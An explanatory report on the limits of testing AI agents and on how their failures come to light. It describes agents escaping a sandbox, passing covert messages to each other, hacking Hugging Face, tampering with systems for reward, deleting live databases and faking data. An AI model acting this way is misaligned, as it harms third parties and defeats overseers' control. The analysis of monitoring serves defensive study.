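The assumption of independence is often the first to fail. The shop's earlier plan was to submit 2,000 hostile emails ten times each. If all 20,000 submissions were independent and none succeeded, the bound would be 0.015%. But copies of one email tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related trials and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the 20,000 submissions count as only about 10,500 independent ones. If every copy of an email always gives the same result, they count as only 2,000, and the bound is ten times higher. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide.

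The choice of what to count can obscure a test's result. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a chat model from 2023, reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so, as Kaur points out, readers cannot work out how often a response was harmful. Testing agents adds another problem because one run can affect the next, as happened in AISI's cyber-range tests.

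The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Without some reason to think the test inputs represent those the agent receives in use, a clean test sets no limit on failures in use.

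A test without failures is weaker evidence of safety against fraudsters, because they choose their inputs. A low average failure rate across hostile emails offers little protection once a fraudster finds one that works. Fraudsters can also keep trying. In the Agent Red Teaming competition, about 3.3% of attacks succeeded. If each of a fraudster's 100 attempts independently had that chance, all of them would fail with probability 0.967^100, or about 3%, so the fraudster would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

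A system that passes a test without failures can still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker. If each attempt had a 0.57% chance of success, the upper bound after 520 trials without a failure, 100 independent attempts would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once, and 520 would have a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, so these estimates can be too high or too low. If a filter blocks white text on a white background, sending the same trick another 99 times gains nothing. But a fraudster who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 100 attempts.

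Another problem, which more trials cannot solve, is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose an unsafe assistant has a 30% chance of detecting the sandbox, and behaves well throughout the test if it does. It will pass at least 30% of the time, no matter how many emails the testers send. A clean result therefore cannot raise the odds that the assistant is safe by more than a factor of about 3.3. If an unsafe assistant would always detect the sandbox, a clean result is no evidence that the assistant is safe. The shop would learn more by making the sandbox harder to recognise, or by examining the assistant's behaviour in real use, than by extending the test.

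Finally, the bound describes only the version that the testers attacked. Any later change, even a repair, could alter the failure rate. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the system. To be confident that a repaired program is at least as reliable as before, they write, engineers seem to have no option but to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. The shop's count of clean trials therefore starts again with version 4, unless the shop has good reason to believe that the change could not affect refunds.

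### The same limit in aircraft software

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about conventional software in aircraft, railways and industrial plants, where safety requirements can be as strict as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to verify such a requirement. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

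Butler and Finelli then asked whether fixing each fault as it appeared would achieve the required reliability sooner. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. A trend fitted to these results reached the required reliability after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

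Testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later repair removes a smaller problem, and the next fault takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test records from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for about 22 times its estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, that average was nearly four times as long, but the total running time had grown to about 70 times the new average.

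They also derive a simple rule for a system that has not failed. An observer who has no prior view of the system's reliability and watches it run without failure for some period should give it an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. If the shop's 2,100 clean trials resemble real use, the rule gives an even chance that the first failure will come within the next 2,100 tasks. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would complete that many in about five hours.

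A stronger conclusion needs evidence from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who want to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only a thousand. The engineers would essentially have to believe the system had that chance before they started testing. Experience with similar products or a mathematical proof about the design could support that belief, but Littlewood and Strigini found that both also fall short for complex software.

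How far this applies to the shop depends on the failure. The shop could probably absorb an occasional $40 refund to the wrong card, so a bound of one in 10,000 might be good enough, and testers could establish it in a sandbox. That bound would probably not be good enough for a reply that exposed the whole customer database. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can support varies with the system and the evidence available. They reject some readers' interpretation of the 1993 argument as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but that doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then become more important. The shop could run 30,000 emails through its sandbox quite cheaply, but it would still have to trust its imitation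 payment service to behave like the real one.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Since 2025, several groups have tried to get more information out of each test than a pass or a fail. If this works, the trial counts in Kaur's table are too pessimistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, note that a prompt the model usually refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They estimate this chance for each prompt and see how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. The growth is close to a straight line on a suitable mathematical scale, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it.

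For the shop, this would mean submitting each of 900 hostile emails many times. One email might misdirect a refund once in 200 attempts and another once in 5,000. The shop could use the pattern in the highest of these rates to forecast the rate for the worst of 90,000 emails. When Jones and colleagues made forecasts on this scale for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, 72% did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

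These experiments used chat models from 2024, and none involved an agent using tools. Most measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, while others used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same source as later prompts and that attackers do not adapt. The forecasts therefore help most with the difference in scale between a test and real use, but they do not remove the other assumptions.

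Other methods deliberately make the failure more common, measure it, and calculate back to the original rate. Reichherzer and colleagues compare versions of a model from before and after the training meant to suppress the failure. They calculate how that training changed the probability of each next word or word fragment, then reverse the change and push it further until failures are frequent enough to count.

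The main example is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the researchers trained to compare secret passcodes without leaking information through timing. It typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs. After they amplified the failure, one batch of 1,024 runs contained 124 mistakes, enough to estimate both the failure rate at that level of amplification and how quickly the rate would fall as they moved back toward the trained model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct counting. The method could estimate failure rates of about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 scored runs, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands.

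*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. The researchers alter the model's internal weights so that the event happens more often, then count each occurrence for less, according to how much more likely the alteration made it. For most of the rarest events in one set of tests, the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is imprecise but far more useful than a count of zero. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the researchers chose events whose true probability they could check. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and concentrates runs on partly written outputs that seem to be heading towards the failure.

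This research has weakened the claim that nobody can measure a rare failure with a test of practical size. A developer with full access to its own model may be able to estimate how often a particular prompt leads to a particular failure, if a program can recognise that failure. The shop rents its model, so it would not normally have both versions or their internal probabilities. Long sequences of tool calls are also much harder to handle than one line of code, and the published tests provide little evidence about them. Each estimate covers only the failure that someone has defined. If the shop knew that its assistant would send one refund in 100,000 to the wrong card, it still would not know how often the assistant gives one customer another's address.

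## How a failure is discovered: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The scoring program checked only whether an agent had the right answer to each problem, so leaving the sandbox did not lower its score. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible. That was nine days after they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and 91 days after agents left the first known trace in OpenAI's own systems.

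These agents ran in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations, not in customer products, according to a technical report the company published on 26 August. OpenAI had left its production safeguards off during the evaluations to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with safeguards on, played a smaller part. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on the functioning or availability of its products. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way, but it shows in unusual detail how a company discovers such behavior.

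### Four stages of discovery

A failure goes through four stages before anyone stops it:

- A trace exists: something the agent did has left a record that someone could find, such as a file or a line in a log.
- Someone sees a signal: a person, or a program that alerts a person, picks that record out from all the others.
- Someone recognises what the signal means: they understand what the agent did and why it matters.
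- Someone acts: a person with the authority to do so stops the agent or takes away what it was using.

Suppose the refund assistant sends $190 to a fraudster's card. The payment service's log is a trace. A bookkeeper who notices that the card doesn't match the order has seen a signal, but she might assume it's a typing mistake. She recognises the failure only when she finds the hidden instruction in the customer's email, and money remains at risk until somebody suspends the assistant's refunds.

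In a large company, different people may reach these stages weeks apart, and someone can recognise part of a failure while missing the rest. Both happened at OpenAI. The table shows the incident stage by stage, with days counted from the first known trace. The "package service" is the internal server the agents downloaded software from.

| Day | Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened | Stage | What it led to |
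|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 April, 07:59 | Agents write their first known file to the package service | Trace | No known response |
| 22 | 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves a message asking other agents for a file | Trace | Other agents begin to read and write messages |
| 36 | About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service; an internal team sees messages and disallowed internet access | Signal | Leaders handling the July outage do not know about the message board |
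| 67 | 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the package service | Trace | Staff find evidence of it nine days later |
| 68 | 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a port sweep, and staff link it to an evaluation | Signal, partial recognition | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 75 | 4 July, late | Agent activity makes the package service unavailable | Signal | Staff begin to restore it |
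| 76 | 5 July, 19:50 | Staff open a security incident | Recognition of the administrator access | Staff take the service offline and revoke credentials |
| 77 | 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt package service goes online | Action | Evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 79 | 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Trace | No recorded alert at OpenAI for 11 days |
| 82 | 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server | Trace, then signals at Hugging Face | The agents expand their access over the weekend |
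| 84 | 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action of the intrusion, after Hugging Face cuts network access | Recognition and action at Hugging Face | Hugging Face reconstructs the attack |
| 87 | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, not knowing whose agents they were | Signal for OpenAI | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 90 | 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual identity activity | Signal | Staff start stopping the runs at 17:37 |
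| 91 | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face find that they are investigating the same credentials | Recognition | OpenAI blocks the evaluation and discloses its role the next day |

OpenAI opened a security incident 76 days after the first file, 54 days after the first message and 40 days after its staff saw agents doing things they were not supposed to. Staff had a rebuilt service online less than five and a half hours after opening the incident, but the agents were back on the internet in under 47 hours.

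### Traces and signals before the outage

OpenAI kept many of its agents off the internet but let them install software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Artifactory had internet access to fetch the packages, so the sandbox depended on a program that could reach the outside world. Many of the agents also shared one Artifactory login, which let agents in separate sandboxes see each other's files there.

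OpenAI's technical report is inconsistent about when this began. Its event table dates the first known file to 20 April, but its main text starts on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that relied on documents it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, also dates the first file to 8 May. Counting from that date, the incident was opened after 58 days instead of 76. The delay could also have been longer than 76 days, because the April file is only the earliest that OpenAI has confirmed.

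On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's written reasoning, which shows that it thought such a note was unlikely to work. From the next day, other agents found notes like this one and added their own, until Artifactory became a message board.

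The shared login let the agents write files, so they could do this without breaking into anything. That probably explains why these traces did not alert anyone, since a tool that looks for intrusions is unlikely to flag a permitted user saving a small file. The agents' transcripts recorded what the files were for, but nobody is known to have read the relevant ones at the time.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe what it did next. The leaders who responded to the outage in July still did not know that the message board existed or why messages between agents mattered. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary, published the same day, it writes that they "should have".

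The delay also affected the models. According to Willison's chronology, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, 16 days after the sighting. That matches OpenAI's description of the research model that later drove the intrusion. The model had access to Artifactory during training, so it could find the messages earlier agents had left. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on. In some other cases, agents earned rewards for solving tasks by tampering with surrounding systems, which made them more likely to do it again. If somebody had acted on the May sighting, OpenAI might have closed the message board before this model learned to use it.

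A second opportunity came a month later. On the evening of 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The next day a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan that checks which of many network connection points respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network.

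The responders recognised a good deal on 27 June, including the message board, which leaders still did not know about on 5 July. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like normal behaviour for the test. The responders do not appear to have found the two new administrator accounts, which would have been harder to dismiss.

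On 29 June, agents began running their own commands on the Artifactory server through add-on programs they had installed, and they kept that access for nearly a week. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented this, though agents in other runs could have found the same instructions on the message board.

### The July outage and the repair

The agents made so many requests that Artifactory became unavailable late on 4 July. According to the main text of OpenAI's report, the company's monitoring systems then triggered an alert on 5 July, but according to the event table, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring the service. In both accounts, the investigation followed the outage. This time the responders found an administrator account and storage areas that nobody had authorised, as well as add-ons that could run commands.

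The responders took Artifactory offline, saved a copy of its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they removed the shared login from new research runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. These steps were sensible, and they fixed the problem the responders had recognised, which was that someone had taken over a server.

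They had not recognised that agents from separate runs were working together and using the server to get online. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The new Artifactory still connected the sandboxes to a program with internet access, so the agents only needed to find another flaw to get back online. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

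On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which may have made the repair look successful at first. OpenAI does not report that anyone took these failures as proof that the repair worked, and they would have proved very little. Even if the attempts had been independent, the zero-failure formula would show only that the next one had at most a 63% chance of succeeding.

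Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July through a flaw that OpenAI had not known about. By that afternoon they also had a new message board. They could no longer write notes in files, so they put their messages in folder names. Some of these agents ran on the research model that had trained while the first message board was open. The rebuild had deleted the old messages but not what the model had learned from them. Unlike ordinary software, an AI model can keep a habit it learned from a fault in its training environment after engineers have fixed the fault.

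Unsolved problems gave the agents a reason to keep trying. ExploitGym had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. An operator watching only the scores would have seen the agents fail the same problems as before, and would not have known that they had started looking for answers elsewhere.

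### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

After returning to the internet, some agents concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks or clues about the scoring. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed and used them together with flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. They first obtained internal data from a production server at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran a command on one at 16:07. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part.

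Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without knowing about OpenAI's evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model sorts through security telemetry, the records that servers and security tools produce about their own activity, to separate real warnings from the many harmless oddities that appear every day. Hugging Face writes that it caught the compromise by correlating several signals, and it does not present any of them as decisive alone.

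Hugging Face published a fuller technical timeline on 27 July, which the IT company noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack. But nobody raised the priority of the alerts as they should have, so the signals were not correlated while the agents were expanding their access. Hugging Face's two accounts are compatible if correlation did expose the attack, but only after its early stages.

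The volume of activity was one of two features that made the attack harder to recognize. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, including preparations on other companies' systems, and 7,677 of them took place on 11 July. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that "the successful path was hidden inside the noise." The agents tried so many routes that most of the records described failed attempts.

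The other was that the agents sent their commands and results in scrambled form through ordinary public websites. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after unscrambling the traffic. The traces were there from the start, but a person reading the logs would not have recognized much of the stolen material.

The timing may also have mattered, because 11 and 12 July were a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face says one of its repairs was to change its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". This suggests that weekend alerts had not reliably done so before, though Hugging Face does not say this.

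A control inside Hugging Face had also failed. On the night of 11 July, the agents used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights over several groups of servers, because its account had far more permission than it needed. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one isolated process to having administrator access across several groups, so staff had little time to recognise an early signal before the damage spread.

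The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The agents had first obtained data from a server less than 58 hours earlier. The team closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

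Hugging Face went through all four stages much faster than OpenAI. It had a clear advantage because nobody was supposed to be attacking its servers. OpenAI's responders had to distinguish an agent doing a hacking exercise from one carrying out a real attack, and much of the activity would have looked the same. Hugging Face could justify cutting the connection without knowing who was responsible or why.

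When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model the system used. It could remove the agents from its own servers but could not stop them where they were running.

### How OpenAI found its own part

OpenAI learned about the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. It assumed the attack was somebody else's, even though the announcement described AI agents working in short-lived sandboxes and OpenAI had evidence in its storage that its own agents had carried out the attack.

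The alert that changed this concerned attacks by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. These attacks had begun on 9 July, and OpenAI says they did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions connected with Artifactory. Agents had forged administrator credentials there six days earlier, but OpenAI's chronology lists no alert about that. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access.

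The agents did much of their most serious damage to OpenAI's systems after the alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after it. Before then, agents gained full control of one of the underlying machines and read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The agents could do this much within a response time that would be respectable against many human intruders.

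While cleaning up on 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account had appeared in its records. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

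Hugging Face had stopped the attack but could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, while OpenAI had the transcripts but had not connected them with an intrusion elsewhere. The connection emerged from a routine request to cancel stolen passwords, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and not from any monitoring system at OpenAI. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, there might have been no alert on 19 July and no request the next day.

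Once OpenAI recognised the connection, it took much stronger measures than it had on 5 July. Within hours, responders had disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely, then removed Artifactory from the sandboxes and began rebuilding their isolation. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

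### Would later monitoring have caught it sooner?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system monitors a model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Before the incident, OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations. If the claim is right, staff would have been alerted by 10 July instead of on 19 July.

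The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". A program scanning every transcript for signs of unauthorised access should have flagged that sentence easily, and OpenAI reports that its monitors were very effective when it ran them on records of the incident.

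Catching a past incident is still easier than catching the next one. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. The shop could similarly study the email that misdirected $190, adjust its filter until it blocked that email, and truthfully announce that the new filter would have prevented the fraud. But customers would learn little about whether the filter would block a fraudster who tried something different. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not look like the 2026 one.

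A monitor's usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms, and OpenAI gives no figure for that. Wijk and colleagues, who did not set out to check OpenAI's claims, report that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have to sort through 200 false alarms along with any real ones. They might then explain away a real alert, or lower the monitor's sensitivity until it missed the first signs of a failure.

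Even paging staff promptly would have achieved only the second stage. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, investigated it and found the message board, then let the run continue. The same people might have given the same advice on 9 July. OpenAI has tried to address this with a rule that makes a pause the default for its most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The port sweep was real, so the rule would have required a pause if it had covered that alert.

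A proper test would fix the monitor's settings in advance and run it on new agents whose failures its designers had not seen. A minority of runs would contain a planted failure, and the staff on duty would not know about the test. OpenAI could then count the failures the monitor missed and the false alarms it raised, and measure how long staff took to stop each run. OpenAI plans automated checks of whether its controls work as intended, which could supply part of this evidence. The claim about July covers only the alert in an incident whose outcome OpenAI already knew.

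## Why outages reveal failures that other signs do not

OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages in its package service for weeks before staff opened a security incident, which they did only after the agents' traffic had made the service unavailable. There is a general argument for expecting many failures of AI agents to come to light this way. It rests on four premises:

- An outage interrupts someone who has a reason to act. A customer who cannot place an order complains, and an engineer cannot go home until the service works again.
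- Companies already measure whether their services are running. A simple program can request a web page every minute and wake an engineer if nothing comes back.
- Unauthorised access, copying and small alterations leave the service working.
- An agent's unwanted actions use the same credentials and tools as its proper work, so the records of both look much alike.

If these all hold, people will find failures that stop a service sooner than silent ones, and will find a larger share of them.

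Small changes are particularly easy to miss. In the gym case, which PBS also covers in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the booking system could keep taking bookings, and the person the assistant removed from the waiting list would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent.

The premise about measurement describes a habit that companies can change. The shop could count refunds to cards that don't match the order, and an alert on that count would make a misdirected refund as noticeable as a crash. But the shop has to think of that check first, whereas one uptime check detects crashes from any cause. The premise about credentials is also weaker when an agent's transcript shows plainly what it was doing, as some transcripts at OpenAI did, but this helps only if a person or a monitoring program reads the transcript.

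### Deleting a database and copying it

Suppose the refund assistant's database credential lets it change and delete records as well as read them. While trying to remove a duplicate order, the assistant deletes the whole order database. The next customer to open the order page gets an error, and the uptime check alerts an engineer a minute later. The engineer traces the delete command to the assistant's account. The failure could go through all four stages of discovery within an hour, even if nobody had been watching the assistant.

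Now suppose a fraudster's email leads the assistant to look up 100 extra customers a day and send him their names and addresses. If it normally makes 1,000 lookups a day, the total rises to 1,100, which a busy Monday could also cause. The database responds as quickly as before, and no customer's data goes missing because the assistant only copies it. After 30 days, the fraudster has the details of 3,000 customers.

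This theft leaves a complete record. The database log contains 3,000 lookups that match no open complaint, and the mailbox contains a month of messages to one stranger. But no one will notice the theft unless they compare the two records or a customer mentions a suspicious phone call. The shop also cannot retrieve the copied addresses, whereas it could restore a deleted database from a backup.

Deletion can also go unnoticed. If the assistant deleted only orders from six years ago, the shop might not notice until its accountant asked for them. People discover a loss when they next need the missing data, which for a live database is usually within minutes.

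### Agents that deleted live databases

Three well-documented deletions involved coding agents customers were using on their own live systems, so these cases are closer to the shop's situation than OpenAI's laboratory evaluations are.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the software platform Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog's copy of a press report, Lemkin found the data gone when he returned to the project, and Replit was able to recover it. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes posts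 in which Lemkin announced the loss and Replit's chief executive confirmed it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent also faked data, which could have left the application working normally.

Alexey Grigorev watched his agent issue the command that deleted his database, but he learned what it had done only from the outage. He runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records what it has built in a "state file", which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform began building duplicates of everything, so he asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates.

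In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes copying the old files to his new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent had then replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent proposed running Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. When he checked the course website, it was down.

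The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, but it was a normal way to do the job Grigorev had assigned, and neither its wording nor the agent's explanation gave him reason to stop it. A reviewer reading the log afterwards might have approved it too. The automatic backups disappeared in the same operation, but their loss didn't stop anything from working, and Grigorev discovered it only when he looked for a backup. Amazon's cloud service restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion, from a copy he could not see.

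Two months later, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It searched for another, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and that he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

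The credential had been dangerous since it was put in that file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that it gave access to the whole account. Railway's system accepted the agent's request as it would have accepted one from an ordinary automated script. If the agent had only read data with the credential, the rental firms would have had their bookings on Saturday morning, and Crane would probably not have learned that anything was wrong. Railway later recovered the data.

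These cases support the claim that people quickly notice when a live database has been deleted. They provide no evidence about how many silent failures people miss, because the owners could write only about deletions they had noticed.

### The LiteLLM attack

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM is a better test because the malicious software was meant to steal information, and stopping the victim's computer did not help it do so. LiteLLM is a package that lets programs use language models from many suppliers. Developers install it about 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python software. Attackers obtained a publishing credential and uploaded versions that collected passwords and access keys from each computer and sent them to an outside server. Many AI agents depend on components like LiteLLM, although no agent had gone wrong in this case.

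According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware contained a mistake. The malware ran every time Python started, and one of its first steps was to start Python again, so each copy launched another until the computer was overloaded.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, was one of the people who installed the compromised LiteLLM package. His own record, FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), describes about 11,000 processes that slowed his laptop to a crawl, though some retellings say it ran out of memory. He forced the laptop to restart at 11:09 UTC, 11 minutes after the package arrived, and asked Claude Code to find out what had happened.

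Claude Code's first analysis was wrong. It described the suspicious command as a normal way to run Python and suggested that one of its own sessions had got stuck in a loop. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 Claude Code found the malicious file. By 12:00 he had emailed PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers, and the official advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), credits him as the reporter. The crash gave him a reason to investigate, but it looked just like an ordinary software fault, and a busier engineer might have accepted the first explanation.

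According to PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine came 2 hours 32 minutes after it. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in that window. LiteLLM (2026) gives an exposure of only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because its time for the first report matches McMahon's. LiteLLM dates the first malicious upload to 10:39, and McMahon's record shows him contacting PyPI at 11:58, 1 hour 19 minutes later.

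The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that without the mistake, the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer and done far more damage, according to InfoQ (2026). A second attack three days later provides a rough check on that claim. SafeDep's *Compromised telnyx on PyPI* (2026) attributes it to the same group, because the malware used an identical encryption key and similar methods. The target, telnyx, was a much less popular package, and PyPI does not mention a crash. Even so, the first report arrived after 1 hour 45 minutes, only 26 minutes slower than for LiteLLM. Reports from a pool of trusted reporters then triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload.

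The comparison is imperfect because security researchers knew this group's methods by then and had reason to look for them, so a first attack without the mistake might have lasted longer. Still, the telnyx case makes "much longer" look less certain than Karpathy suggested. Researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware, and people whose job is to look for silent failures can find them quickly, but the shop has nobody scanning its assistant's replies this way.

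### How long intruders go unnoticed

Large-scale figures on silent failures exist for security breaches in general, but not for AI agents. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The table shows how the affected organisations first learned of an intrusion. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock an organisation's data and demand payment to release it.

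| Who raised the alarm | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

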